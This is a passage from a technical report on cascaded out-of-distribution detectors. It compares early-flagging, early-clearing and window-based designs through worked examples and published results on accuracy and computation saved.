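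They also conclude that the cascade reduces both misses and false flags. They reason that an engineer can raise the autoencoder's threshold, which causes fewer false flags, and rely on the classifier to catch the outliers that now get through. This could work, but the experiment doesn't test it and supports only the claim of better detection. The results include false flags from the second stage only. The paper gives no false-flag rate for the autoencoder at its threshold of 5 and doesn't compare other thresholds. If the autoencoder's threshold stays the same, adding a stage that can only flag more inputs can't reduce the number of false flags.

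### Several exits in one network

The stages can also sit at different depths of a single classifier, so each builds on the computation already done. *MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) uses an image classifier with five exits and computes an OOD score from a small classifier at each one. Reaching the first exit takes about a quarter of the full network's computation.

An image's file size after lossless compression determines which of the five exits it takes. The exit number is that size divided by the largest size among the ID images, multiplied by five and rounded up. A plain digit compresses well and leaves at the first exit, while a cluttered street scene goes to the fourth or fifth. The exit's score is the energy, −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), where fⱼ is the raw score of class j. Energy is low when at least one class has a high raw score. Subtracting the average energy of ID images at the same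 exit makes the scores comparable, so one threshold can serve all five exits.

Compared with running the full network, this approach cut computation by up to 71% on the simplest images and by 22% on average over ten OOD datasets. Detection did not suffer, with an FPR95 of 57.2% when CIFAR-100 was the ID data, compared with 59.2% for the energy score at the last exit.

MOOD tests each image once, at an exit chosen by file size, and that exit can either accept or flag the image. Simple normal images therefore leave early too, so MOOD is not early flagging in the strict sense. Lin and colleagues also tested the strict rule, running the exits in order. It used 13% less computation than the file-size rule, but its FPR95 was higher (66.4% against 57.1%). Choosing an exit at random gave a lower FPR95 than the strict rule, 60.8%, for the same amount of computation, although its AUROC was slightly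 worse (0.830 against 0.840).

They attribute the weak result to thresholds that are a poor guide to the best exit for an OOD image, since the network wasn't trained on OOD images. False flags that add up across exits may also have contributed. If each of the five exits wrongly flags 5% of normal images, together they flag more than 5%, so keeping the total at 5% requires a more lenient threshold at every exit. The higher miss rate suggests that the measurement includes this adjustment, because with unchanged thresholds the extra exits could only have added flags and lowered the miss rate.

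In *Efficient out-of-distribution detection via layer-adaptive scoring and early stopping*, Wang and colleagues (2024) attach a detector to each layer of an ordinary classifier, and each detector learns a boundary around the normal features at its layer. Stopping early saved 19% to 65% of the computation on average, depending on the classifier and the ID data, and up to 99.1% on images of a single colour. The 99.1% must refer to the OOD images alone, because half of the test images were normal and nearly all normal images have to run through the whole network, so the saving over all test images could not be much more than 50%. The savings were small for OOD images that resemble the training data. With one classifier trained on CIFAR-10, stopping early saved 98% of the computation on single-colour images but only 4% on photographs of scenes.

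SkipOOD uses networks that save computation by skipping layers, with gates that decide which layers to run for each input. Haque and colleagues found that the features at these gates help reveal unusual inputs, so they added an uncertainty score and an exit detector to each gate. They report detection results competitive with other methods and a nearly 50% reduction in resource use.

### Cascaded Early Rejection

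The Cascaded Early Rejection (CER) method of Peng and colleagues follows the early-flagging rule exactly, with two filters ahead of the final classifier.

The first stage measures fine detail with the Laplacian, which compares each value in an image with its neighbours. A common version multiplies the value by four and subtracts the values above, below, left and right of it. In a flat area where every value is 5, the result is 4 × 5 − 20 = 0. It is also 0 on a steady slope, such as a value of 4 with 3 on its left, 5 on its right and 4 above and below. A lone 9 surrounded by 5s gives 36 − 20 = 16. The results are therefore small in smooth areas and large in noisy ones.

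CER applies the operation to the output of the network's first layers, a set of filtered versions of the image called channels. For each channel, it averages the absolute results over all positions and takes the logarithm. The score is the mean of the K highest channel values, because a fault that affects only a few channels could be too diluted to detect in an average over all of them. Noise scores unusually high, while digits and house numbers score lower than CIFAR-100 photographs, so the stage flags any score outside a range derived from normal images.

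The second stage works on features from the middle of the network. The plain energy score has a weakness there, because sharp edges and noise can make the feature vector very long. A long vector tends to produce high raw scores, and high raw scores mean low energy, so noise can look more normal than a real photograph. CER avoids this by using only the vector's direction. It represents each class j by a prototype μⱼ, a weighted average of the features of the class's training images, scaled to length 1. The score for a feature vector z is

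E(z) = −log Σⱼ exp(κⱼ · zᵀμⱼ / ‖z‖),

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and κⱼ reflects how tightly class j clusters around its prototype. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between z and the prototype.

Suppose two classes have prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and κ is 10 for both. The vector A = (2, 0) points in the same direction as the first prototype. The vector B = (10, 10) is about seven times as long as A and points halfway between the two prototypes.

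| Vector | Energy if zᵀμⱼ is the raw score | Energy from direction only |
|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | −2.1 | −10.0 |
| B = (10, 10) | −10.7 | −7.8 |

Higher energy indicates a more unusual vector. The plain score ranks A as more unusual because it is short, while the directional score ranks B as more unusual because it matches neither class well. Müller and Hein's normalised Mahalanobis distance removes the effect of vector length for a similar reason.

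With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Peng and colleagues compared CER with PALM, an earlier detector that learns several prototypes per class. The FPR95 for each set of OOD images was:

| OOD images | PALM | CER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34.46% | 0.05% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 41.56% | 24.63% |
| Textures | 44.06% | 26.49% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03% | 2.90% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10.58% | 12.42% |
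| Places365 (scenes) | 67.80% | 70.55% |
| Average | 33.58% | 22.84% |

More than half of the average improvement comes from MNIST. Without it, the averages would be 33.4% and 27.4%. The second stage caught almost all the digits, so most of the improvement does not come from the simple first-stage filter. On Places365, the hardest set, CER did slightly worse than PALM.

The first stage did best on iSUN, where it caught over 60% of the images. This is odd for a filter that looks at fine detail, because iSUN consists of photographs of ordinary scenes. Part of the reason may be how the photographs were shrunk to the 32 × 32 pixels of CIFAR images. Wang and colleagues found that linear interpolation, a common resizing method, leaves artefacts that make OOD images easy to detect, so they switched to a better method. Peng and colleagues also resized their OOD images but don't name the method they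 used.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, CER had an average FPR95 of 12.93%, about the same as PALM's 13.08%. kNN+, an older method that measures the distance to the nearest training images, did slightly better at 12.47%.

The tests with damaged images are closer to the original argument about broken sensors. Peng and colleagues added dead pixels and stripes to CIFAR-100 images to imitate a failing sensor, and CER had an FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 25.6% for PALM. CER also had lower rates than PALM for fog and poor exposure (5.8% against 8.1%) and for transmission errors (28.3% against 61.3%). These results are the paper's best evidence for an early filter, provided that the operator wants to reject damaged pictures of familiar objects.

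CER reduced computation by 18% to 32%, depending on the detector it was combined with. These figures also depend on the share of OOD images in the test, which the paper doesn't state, but we can work out a minimum. Suppose the cascade wrongly flags 5% of normal images and, generously, that flagged images need no computation. If a share π of the images is OOD, the saving is at most π + 0.05(1 − π), so a 32% saving requires π to be at least 28%. Under the same assumptions, a system in which 1% of inputs are OOD could save at most about 6%, mostly from normal images flagged by mistake.

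### How false flags add up

Under early flagging, each extra stage is another chance to flag a normal input by mistake. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the shares of ID inputs that three stages would wrongly flag. The first stage accepts a share 1 − a₁. If the stages make their mistakes independently, the second accepts a share 1 − a₂ of these, and the third a share 1 − a₃ of what remains. The false-flag rate of the whole cascade is therefore

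F = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃).

If each of three stages flags 1% of the normal inputs it receives, the cascade flags 2.97% of all normal inputs (F). If each stage flags 5%, a common setting for a single detector, F rises to 14.3%. To keep F at 5%, each stage can flag only about 1.7%.

The formula assumes that the stages make mistakes independently, but real stages often make some of the same mistakes. If three stages each flagged 1% of ID inputs, F would range from 1% if they all flagged the same inputs to 3% if no input was flagged twice. The formula is exact without the independence assumption if a₂ and a₃ are measured only on the ID inputs that reach those stages.

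*SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz et al., 2026) describes filters for MonuMAI, an app that identifies which of four architectural styles a monument in a user's photograph belongs to. Users also send it sculptures, ordinary buildings and pictures of unrelated things. The researchers put four filters in front of the app, which reject images that are not real-world photographs, photographs without a building, buildings that are not monuments, and monuments in other styles. They tested the filters on 6,354 images, most of them uploaded by users, and 84% of the images were OOD.

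The four filters accepted 97.8%, 98.0%, 94.2% and 81.2% of the images they should accept. (The first two figures cover all real-world photographs and all buildings, not only monuments in the four styles.) The first three rates are high, but the product of all four is 73.3%, so independent filters would reject 26.7% of legitimate photographs. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 23.75%, as expected if some photographs are difficult for several filters. The app's original check rejected only 10% of legitimate photographs, but it let through 25% of OOD images, compared with about 2% for the four filters. The cascade may suit an app that receives mostly irrelevant pictures, but it would reject almost a quarter of users with a suitable photograph.

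Wang and colleagues had the same problem with detectors on every layer and solved it by voting. An image stops early only after k detectors have flagged it. Each detector's threshold is set to flag 1% of normal images, assuming the scores are Gaussian. With sixteen independent detectors, 15% of normal images would get at least one flag, but only about 0.05% would get three or more. Detectors on neighbouring layers are hardly independent, so the real reduction will be smaller. Voting also saves less computation than stopping at the first flag, because an image stays in the network until it has enough flags. When Wang and colleagues raised k from two to three, most single-colour images stopped at the third layer instead of the second. They also used 500 OOD images to choose k, which an engineer with only ID data could not do.

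### What early flagging saves when outliers are rare

The three-stage example from the first section shows how these effects combine. It has 100 OOD inputs among 10,000, and its stages use 1, 2 and 30 units per input. Suppose each stage wrongly flags 1% of the ID inputs that reach it, and the stages detect 60%, 50% and 70% of the OOD inputs that reach them.

| Stage | Inputs received | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Computation |
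|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 10,000 | 60 | 99 | 10,000 |
| Distance to cluster centres | 9,841 | 20 | 98 | 19,682 |
| Repeated sampling | 9,723 | 14 | 97 | 291,690 |
| Total | | 94 | 294 | about 321,400 |

The cascade finds 94 of the 100 OOD inputs, although no stage detects more than 70% of those it receives. It also produces 294 false flags, so only about one flag in four is correct. Running all three stages on every input would take 330,000 units, so the cascade saves 2.6%. Even this small saving comes mostly from mistakes. About 2,500 of the 8,600 units saved come from OOD inputs that left early, and the other 6,100 come from normal inputs that the first two stages wrongly flagged. (Repeated sampling alone would take 300,000 units, less than the whole cascade.)

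Better detectors would hardly change this. If the first stage flagged all 100 OOD inputs and no normal ones, skipping the later stages would save 32 units for each flagged input, a saving of 1%. The 9,900 normal inputs would still go through all three stages, because under this rule no earlier stage can clear them.

The saving grows in a straight line with the share π of OOD inputs. With the rates above, it is about 1.9% + 74.5% × π:

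| Share of inputs that are OOD | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 76% |

Early flagging saves substantial computation only when outliers are common. This can happen in a public app whose users upload all kinds of pictures, or temporarily when a camera fails and every frame it sends is broken. A research benchmark with as many OOD images as normal ones therefore greatly overstates the savings for a system that rarely receives an outlier. Where outliers are rare, the reason to flag them early is better detection, as in Yang and colleagues' system, whose first stage screens for far outliers that the specialised classifier tends to miss.

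## The case for clearing obvious normal inputs early

When outliers are rare, nearly all the computation goes into normal inputs. Early clearing can release a typical input after the test that needs the least computation, whereas early flagging would run every test on it. People who favour early clearing expect it to save a lot of computation and to produce few false flags, because an input is flagged only if every stage flags it.

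*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a cascade for computer security in which simple detectors picked out 4,732 of 422,509 events a day, or about 1%. Merging related signals left 85 alerts for a language model to examine, while another 21 rare and severe signals bypassed it. Analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false. Calls to the more expensive of two language models cost $0.76 a day. Running that model on every event at the same price per call would cost about $3,800.

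### The face detector that set the pattern

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a face detector that processed 15 video frames a second on an ordinary computer of the time, about 15 times as fast as what was probably the fastest earlier detector. The detector scans each picture region by region, at many positions and sizes. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, also by Viola and Jones, estimates that a typical picture has about 50,000 regions, of which at most a few dozen contain a face.

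Each test measures a simple feature of the image. One compares the brightness of the strip across the eyes with that of the cheeks below, because the eyes are usually darker. A training method called AdaBoost selects useful features one at a time and combines them into a classifier. A single classifier with 200 features found 95% of faces and mistook one in 14,084 other regions for a face. In a picture with 50,000 regions, that means three or four false detections. More features would reduce the errors but slow down the test for every region.

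The solution was a cascade of 38 classifiers. In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, a longer account of the same detector, Viola and Jones give the first stage only two features and set its threshold low enough to pass nearly every face. The stage also passes about half of the regions without a face, so it would be useless as a face detector on its own, but it rejects the other half with about 60 processor instructions each. The second stage uses ten features and rejects 80% of the regions without a face, again keeping almost all faces.

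These figures roughly explain the detector's speed. The third stage has 25 features, so the first three stages should use 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 9.5 features per region on average. The measured average for all 38 stages was lower, at 8 features out of 6,060, perhaps because the test pictures contained more plain background. On average, fewer than two stages ran on each region.

To check whether the speed reduced accuracy, Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers. The two were about equally accurate, and the cascade was nearly ten times as fast. On a standard test of 130 pictures with 507 faces, the full detector found 91.4% of the faces and made 50 false detections in 75 million regions. About nine in ten detections were right, although there was only one face for every 148,000 regions.

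In OOD detection, the rare OOD input is like the face, and ordinary ID inputs are like the background. Viola and Jones say a region is "rejected" when it leaves early, but in this report's terms the stage clears it as normal. Finding a face corresponds to flagging an input.

Viola and Jones had 4,916 labelled faces, so they could lower each stage's threshold until nearly all of them passed to the next stage. They also trained each later stage on background regions that earlier stages had wrongly passed. But an engineer who has only ID inputs cannot measure how many OOD inputs a stage clears.

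### Why false flags fall faster than detections

Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the shares of ID inputs that three stages find suspicious, each measured on the inputs that reach the stage. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the same shares for OOD inputs. The cascade flags an input only if all three stages find it suspicious, so its false-flag rate F and its detection rate D are

F = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ and D = d₁ × d₂ × d₃.

Each extra stage lowers both rates. The method works because a product of small numbers shrinks very quickly, while a product of numbers close to 1 shrinks slowly. Viola and Jones give the example of ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of other regions. Together they keep 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces, but only 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, of the other regions. (An engineer can also work backwards from such totals to a target for each stage.)

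As with early flagging, the formulas require independent errors if the engineer measures each stage separately on all inputs. Suppose three stages find 10%, 20% and 10% of all ID inputs suspicious, and 95%, 95% and 90% of all OOD inputs. Depending on how much their judgements overlap, the detection rate D can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, and the false-flag rate F anywhere from 0% to 10%. A low F therefore depends on the stages finding different normal inputs suspicious, while overlap has proportionally little effect on D.

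The example with 9,900 ID and 100 OOD inputs shows the effect on computation. The stages again use 1, 2 and 30 units per input and have the rates just given, this time measured on the inputs that reach each stage:

| Stage | Inputs received | ID inputs cleared | OOD inputs cleared | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 10,000 | 8,910 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Distance to cluster centres | 1,085 | 792 | 5 | 2,170 |
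| Repeated sampling | 288 | 178 | 9 | 8,650 |
| Total | | 9,880 | 19 | about 20,800 |

The cascade finds 81 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises about 20 false flags, so about four out of five flags are correct. Running all three stages on every input would take 330,000 units, so the cascade saves 94%.

Almost all of this saving comes from normal inputs. An ID input uses 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.8 units on average, while an OOD input uses about 30, because it usually goes through every stage. The saving therefore shrinks as OOD inputs become more common:

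| Share of inputs that are OOD | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 100% | 9% |

A cascade that clears normal inputs early spends the most computation on abnormal ones, the reverse of a cascade that flags abnormal inputs early. A failed camera that sends only broken frames would raise the average computation per frame from about 2 units to 30. Hardware sized for normal traffic would then have far too little capacity.

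These results are not directly comparable with those of the early-flagging example, because the thresholds are different. In that example, each stage marked only 1% of ID inputs as suspicious. Here the stages can mark 10% or 20%, because inputs marked at the first two stages are only sent on to another test. The two examples illustrate how each rule works but don't show which one is better.

The rates assumed here are also optimistic for a cheap first stage. The detector with normally distributed scores in the first section had to mark 61% of ID inputs as suspicious, not 10%, to catch 95% of OOD inputs. If it replaced only the first stage here, the cascade would raise about 121 false flags instead of 20 but still save 81% of the computation. Even a mediocre first stage can save a lot of computation, as long as most normal inputs are cleared before repeated sampling.

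### Savings in video and sensor data

*Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how the saving changes with the rarity of unusual events in surveillance video. The system first drops frames without movement, then uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare the remaining frames with written rules of normal behaviour for the scene and with a general list of 339 actions. It clears frames that match the normal rules well. A vision-language model, which takes about ten times as long as CLIP, describes the others in words for a final check. Zheng and colleagues required the first filter to keep more than 95% of the anomalous frames.

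| Share of anomalous frames | Time with the language model on every frame | Time with both stages | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 42% | 0.35 hours | 0.23 hours | 34% |
| 5% | 2.98 hours | 0.30 hours | 90% |
| 1% | 14.63 hours | 0.69 hours | 95% |

The AUROC was about 0.83 with both stages and 0.84 with the language model alone.

The savings with 5% and 1% anomalies are probably too high for a real camera. Zheng and colleagues made anomalies rarer by copying normal frames, which enlarged the test set up to 42 times. Excluding the filter's own running time, the language model ran for between 0.21 and 0.24 hours at all three anomaly rates, so the copies added almost nothing to that. In the original mix, the model must have processed about 63% of the frames (0.22 of 0.35 hours). Only 42% of all frames were anomalous, so the filter passed on at least a third of the normal ones. If it also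 passed on a third of a camera's new normal frames, the saving with 1% anomalies would be closer to 60%.

*CARE* (Chao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to time series such as server measurements and heart signals. A small autoencoder reconstructs each stretch of data, and a gate converts the reconstruction errors into a confidence that the stretch is normal. The gate learns from the expensive detector's scores on the training data, where the 70% of stretches with the lowest scores count as safe. In use, the 20% of stretches with the lowest confidence go to the expensive detector. The others keep the autoencoder's score, converted to a common scale. The system could still flag one of them if its score were high enough, so it clears inputs early only in a loose sense.

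If the small model took no time, sending 20% of the data to the expensive detector would make the system five times as fast. The paper's summary gives a speed-up of 2.7 to 4.8 times over the most accurate existing detectors. In the main results, where CrossAD was the expensive detector, the lowest speed-up over it was 2.2 times, on one set of spacecraft data. Detection quality was higher than with CrossAD alone on six of eight datasets. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the small model clearing normal stretches that CrossAD would have wrongly flagged. The product formula predicts this reduction in false flags.

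The gate always passes on 20% of the data, however many anomalies there are. This was enough for the eight datasets, in which anomalies made up 0.57% to 16.27% of the data. If a fault made 40% of the readings anomalous, at least half of those anomalies would stay with the small model.

The choice of gate also matters a lot. When Chao and colleagues replaced the gate with plain reconstruction error and again sent about 20% of the data to CrossAD, the average quality score on four datasets fell from 0.80 to 0.68. Choosing the 20% at random gave 0.76. Most of the loss came from one water-quality dataset, where plain reconstruction error scored 0.51 and random choice scored 0.87. On the other three, the two methods scored about the same. Plain reconstruction error is the first stage in the example above, so an engineer should at least check that it beats random choice.

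*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design for monitoring requests to Google's Gemini models. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and consults a separate language model in about 8% of cases. The combination had a lower error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks, not OOD inputs, and it can flag clear cases as well as dismiss them without the language model.

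### The first stage limits the whole cascade

If the first stage clears an OOD input, no later stage runs on it. In the worked example, five of the 100 OOD inputs leave this way, so even perfect later stages could find only 95. More generally, the cascade's detection rate D can't be higher than the first stage's rate d₁, and the first stage uses the least compute and is often the weakest detector. Viola and Jones met the same limit when they varied the last stage's threshold to find more faces. Once that stage let everything through, they could raise the detection rate further only by loosening the stage before it.

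The limit can be very low for some kinds of input. Denouden and colleagues' autoencoder for the digit 8 had an FPR95 of 99.8%. If it were the first stage of a cascade at that threshold, the cascade could detect at most 0.2% of the other digits, regardless of the later stages.

One way to reduce the risk is to require a second test to agree before clearing an input. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for alarms in water networks. An alarm can be due to a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, an unusual but harmless operation, or a broken sensor. Jev, a model that returns probabilities in about a second, first classifies six hours of readings. The system accepts Jev's answer only if it is one of the last two causes, which count as benign, and a set of six hand-written rules gives the same answer. All other alarms go to a large language model.

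Across eight test sets, most of them with 200 alarms, accepting every benign verdict from Jev would have cleared 8.4 physical faults per set by mistake. Using the rules as a second check reduced this to 1.9, but it also reduced the share of alarms that the screen could settle from 45% to 29%.

For the final test, Mu and colleagues simulated two new sets of 200 alarms. The screen settled 69 alarms in one set and 76 in the other. It could have correctly settled at most 100 per set, because the other half were attacks or physical faults. The average time per decision fell from 43.5 to 30.6 seconds. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each cause and then averages over the four causes, was no worse than with the language model alone.

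That average does not show that the screen caused some attacks to be missed. One of the two sets contained kinds of events that were not used to design the screen. Of the 76 alarms the screen cleared in that set, 21 were attacks and 10 were stopped pumps. The language model would have missed many of these attacks anyway, but not all. It gave 20 of the set's 50 attacks a verdict other than benign on its own, and 15 behind the screen. With a second language model, the number fell from 30 to 23. In the set with familiar kinds of events, it fell only from 39 to 37 with the first model and from 38 to 37 with the second.

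An OOD detector is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, so the larger loss matters more here. Mu and colleagues suggest clearing an alarm only if Jev also gives a low probability of an attack. This would probably catch some of the missed attacks, but it would also send more alarms to the language model and save less time.

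## The case for passing on only the doubtful inputs

A cascade that can only flag inputs early runs every test on an ordinary input, and one that can only clear them early runs every test on a typical out-of-distribution input. A two-sided exit avoids both problems by passing on only the inputs that score inside a window around the threshold. Xia and Bouganis explain why this should be a good use of extra computation.

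### Why extra computation helps mainly near the threshold

An OOD detector either flags an input or accepts it. A second stage is useful only when it corrects a wrong decision. Xia and Bouganis argue that this happens mostly with inputs that score close to the threshold, because the first stage makes most of its mistakes there and a better stage can most easily correct those mistakes.

The idea applies to deep ensembles, where the score can be the average of the networks' scores. Suppose there are two networks and the threshold is 10. If the first network gives an input a score of 9, the average exceeds the threshold when the second gives it more than 11. If the first score is 4, the second has to be more than 16. Two networks trained on the same data will rarely disagree that much, so running the second one on an input that scored 4 would almost always be a waste.

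Most early-exit systems use a single cut-off. If the first network is confident, its answer stands, and every other input goes to the next network. This makes sense for classification, because the images the first network is least confident about are the most likely to be misclassified, but much less sense for out-of-distribution detection, because those same images are the most obvious ones to flag.

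Suppose the first network's threshold accepts 80% of normal images, and there is enough computation to run a second network on 10% of them. A single cut-off would pick the 10% with the highest scores. The first network would have flagged all of these anyway, and the second would mostly flag them too. Images just below the threshold reach the second network only if the cut-off passes on more than 20%. A window from the 75th to the 85th percentile of scores also passes on 10%, but these are the images closest to the threshold.

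In Xia and Bouganis's experiments with a single cut-off, the classifier's accuracy rose quickly with a little extra computation, but the decisions to accept or reject its predictions barely improved until the cut-off passed the threshold.

### The window rule step by step

Before using the cascade, an engineer sets it up with held-out ID inputs:

1. Choose what share of ID inputs to accept, such as 80% or 95%, and find the threshold τ at which the first network does so.
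2. Go a fixed number of percentiles up and down from τ to get the edges of the window, t₁ and t₂. Ten percentiles on either side put 20% of ID inputs inside it.
3. Run the held-out inputs through the whole cascade, and set a final threshold from the scores they leave with.

Xia and Bouganis then process each new input as follows:

1. Run the first network and compute the score U.
2. If U lies outside the window, stop and keep this score.
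3. Otherwise, run the next network and recompute U from all the networks run so far. Every network except the last has its own window, and the last one always ends the process.
4. Flag the input if U is above the final threshold.

The method applies one final threshold to all the scores, whichever stage they come from, so every stage has to use the same kind of score. Xia and Bouganis don't expect the method to work if one network uses the top probability and another uses energy, because the two can have very different ranges. Reconstruction error and repeated sampling don't share a scale either, so a cascade of these two needs separate thresholds for each stage. Kramár and colleagues use this simpler form in their monitor for cyberattack requests. Their probe has two thresholds, and the language model makes the final decision on requests that score between them.

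The window improves decisions only near the threshold it was built for. If an operator later moves the final threshold outside the window, inputs near the new threshold will have scores from the first network alone, so the operator would have to redraw the window. For the same reason, measures that cover all thresholds, such as the AUROC, are a poor way to judge a particular window.

### Results on ImageNet

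The main experiments tested selective classification, in which a system accepts the predictions that are probably right and rejects the others. All the images were ID, so the task was to catch the classifier's own mistakes. One measure was coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of predictions the system can accept with no more than 5% of them wrong. At a coverage of 54.2%, it would accept 542 predictions out of 1,000, and about 27 of those would be wrong.

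Xia and Bouganis compared one ResNet-50 classifier, an ensemble of two, and a cascade that ran the second network only on images inside a window of ten percentiles on either side:

| | One network | Cascade | Both networks on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 5% risk | 54.2% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Errors among accepted predictions at 80% coverage | 12.9% | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| Operations per image | 4.09 billion | 4.91 billion | 8.18 billion |
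| Average time per image on a CPU | 39.7 ms | 50.6 ms | 84.2 ms |
| Images per second on a GPU | 826 | 687 | 439 |

The cascade achieved 85% of the ensemble's gain in coverage with 20% more operations than a single network. The slowdown in practice was similar. The average time per image rose 27% on the CPU, and the GPU processed 17% fewer images per second. Four out of five images take about 40 ms, but the rest take about 84 ms, so a system with a strict time limit for each image has to allow for the longer time.

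A cascade can also use computation more efficiently than a larger network. A window-based cascade of two medium-sized EfficientNets had about the same coverage as a single larger EfficientNet, with less than 30% of its operations.

### How OOD inputs fill the window

To test OOD detection, Xia and Bouganis mixed ImageNet photographs with equal numbers of OOD images, either of varied objects or of plants. Adding a second network reliably lowered the miss rate, while switching to a larger single network sometimes didn't. In most tests, the cascades did at least as well as single networks that used similar amounts of computation. They did worse in some tests because too many OOD images fell inside the window and needed the second network.

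The slowdown was greatest with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Only 5% of ID images score above this threshold, so the window can't extend ten percentiles upwards. It covers 15% of ID images, and its upper edge is the highest score among the held-out ID images. The first network can then flag an image on its own only if it scores above that edge, which makes the rule almost the same as early clearing. About half of the mixed traffic went to the second network. This included only 15% of the ID images, so about 85% of the OOD images must have gone there.

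Xia and Bouganis solved this by resetting the window from the mixed traffic, so that 10% of all incoming images fell on either side of the threshold. This requires only the first network's scores, not labels. A live system can update the percentiles as inputs arrive, and a system that processes stored data can run the first network on everything before choosing which inputs to pass on. With the reset window, the cascades matched or beat single networks in every test.

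The reset limits how much computation the cascade uses, even if more inputs would benefit from a second test. In the half-and-half mix, it reduces the pass-on rate from about 50% to 20%, and the first network alone screens the other 80%. The reset is hardly necessary when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs were OOD, the original window would pass on 0.99 × 15% + 0.01 × 85%, or about 16%.

### Two-sided exits in newer systems

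Hospitals could use the same rule to decide which chest X-rays need attention first. *Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that runs on a local computer and sends doubtful cases to a large model on a remote server. The cascade detects urgent cases, not OOD inputs. The small model decides alone if its top probability is high enough and its entropy low enough. With only two classes, entropy always falls as the top probability rises, so the two conditions together pass on the cases whose probability falls within a single window around 50%.

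With thresholds chosen to pass on about 20% of cases to the large model, the cascade passed on 20.3% in the test. The AUROC was 0.842 for the small model, 0.941 for the cascade and 0.962 for the large model. The average times were 14, 103 and 450 ms, respectively. The cascade therefore achieved 83% of the large model's AUROC gain over the small model in 23% of the large model's time.

A hospital may not be able to reproduce that gain. The large model takes a written report as input along with the image, but radiologists write their reports only after triage, and the cascade would have to run before then. When Yang and colleagues used reports generated by a language model instead, the large model's AUROC was only 0.78 to 0.83, depending on the report. The AUROC of 0.962 therefore probably depends on having real reports.

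*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) screens prompts for unsafe content. Its first stage passes on a prompt if it puts the probability of "unsafe" between 0.30 and 0.70. In a test with 130 prompts, it passed on seven, and the cascade classified 129 correctly. But the first stage took 38.9 ms per prompt on a CPU, while the second took 21.8 ms on a specialised chip. The cascade averaged 41.6 ms, almost twice as long as the second stage alone. It reduced the load on the chip, but passing on few prompts can't save time if the first stage is slower than the second.

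A looser version of the idea does detect OOD inputs. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) lets a language model choose up to three of nine detectors for each image and stop early if the evidence seems sufficient. On microscope images of tissue, it averaged 2.6 detector runs per image and had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.787 for a weighted combination of all nine. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.766 from 2.3 runs. The weights, which came from a labelled sample of the new data, therefore mattered more than the choice of detectors. The run count also excludes the language models that manage the process, which may need far more computation than the skipped detectors would have.

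### A worked example with reconstruction error and sampling

The example with 9,900 ID and 100 OOD inputs shows what a two-sided exit can save. This version has only two stages, reconstruction error at 1 unit per input and repeated sampling at 30 units. Suppose the first stage flags 0.2% of ID inputs and 55% of OOD inputs, passes on 20% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, and clears the rest. Of the inputs that reach it, sampling then flags 2% of the ID inputs and 85% of the OOD inputs.

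| Stage | Inputs received | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | OOD inputs cleared | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 10,000 | 19.8 | 55 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Repeated sampling | 2,020 | 39.6 | 34 | 6 | 60,600 |
| Total | | 59.4 | 89 | 11 | 70,600 |

The cascade finds 89 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises about 59 false flags, so 60% of its flags are correct. Running both stages on every input would take 310,000 units, and the cascade uses 77% fewer.

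In general, each rate is the share that the first stage flags at once plus the share that it passes on and the second stage flags. For the false-flag rate F and the detection rate D, this gives

F = 0.002 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.6% and D = 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 89%.

An ID input uses 1 + 0.20 × 30 = 7 units on average, and an OOD input uses 1 + 0.40 × 30 = 13. These two figures are fairly close, so the saving depends much less on the mix of inputs than it does with early flagging or early clearing. The picture changes if most OOD inputs fall inside the window, as they did in the ImageNet tests:

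| Share of inputs that are OOD | Saving if 40% of OOD inputs are passed on | Saving if 85% of OOD inputs are passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 77% |
| 10% | 75% | 71% |
| 50% | 68% | 46% |
| 100% | 58% | 15% |

The assumed first stage is also fairly good. If the detector with normally distributed scores from the first section flagged and passed on the same shares of ID inputs, it would clear 14 of the 100 OOD inputs instead of 5, and the cascade would find 81 instead of 89.

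### Confident errors outside the window

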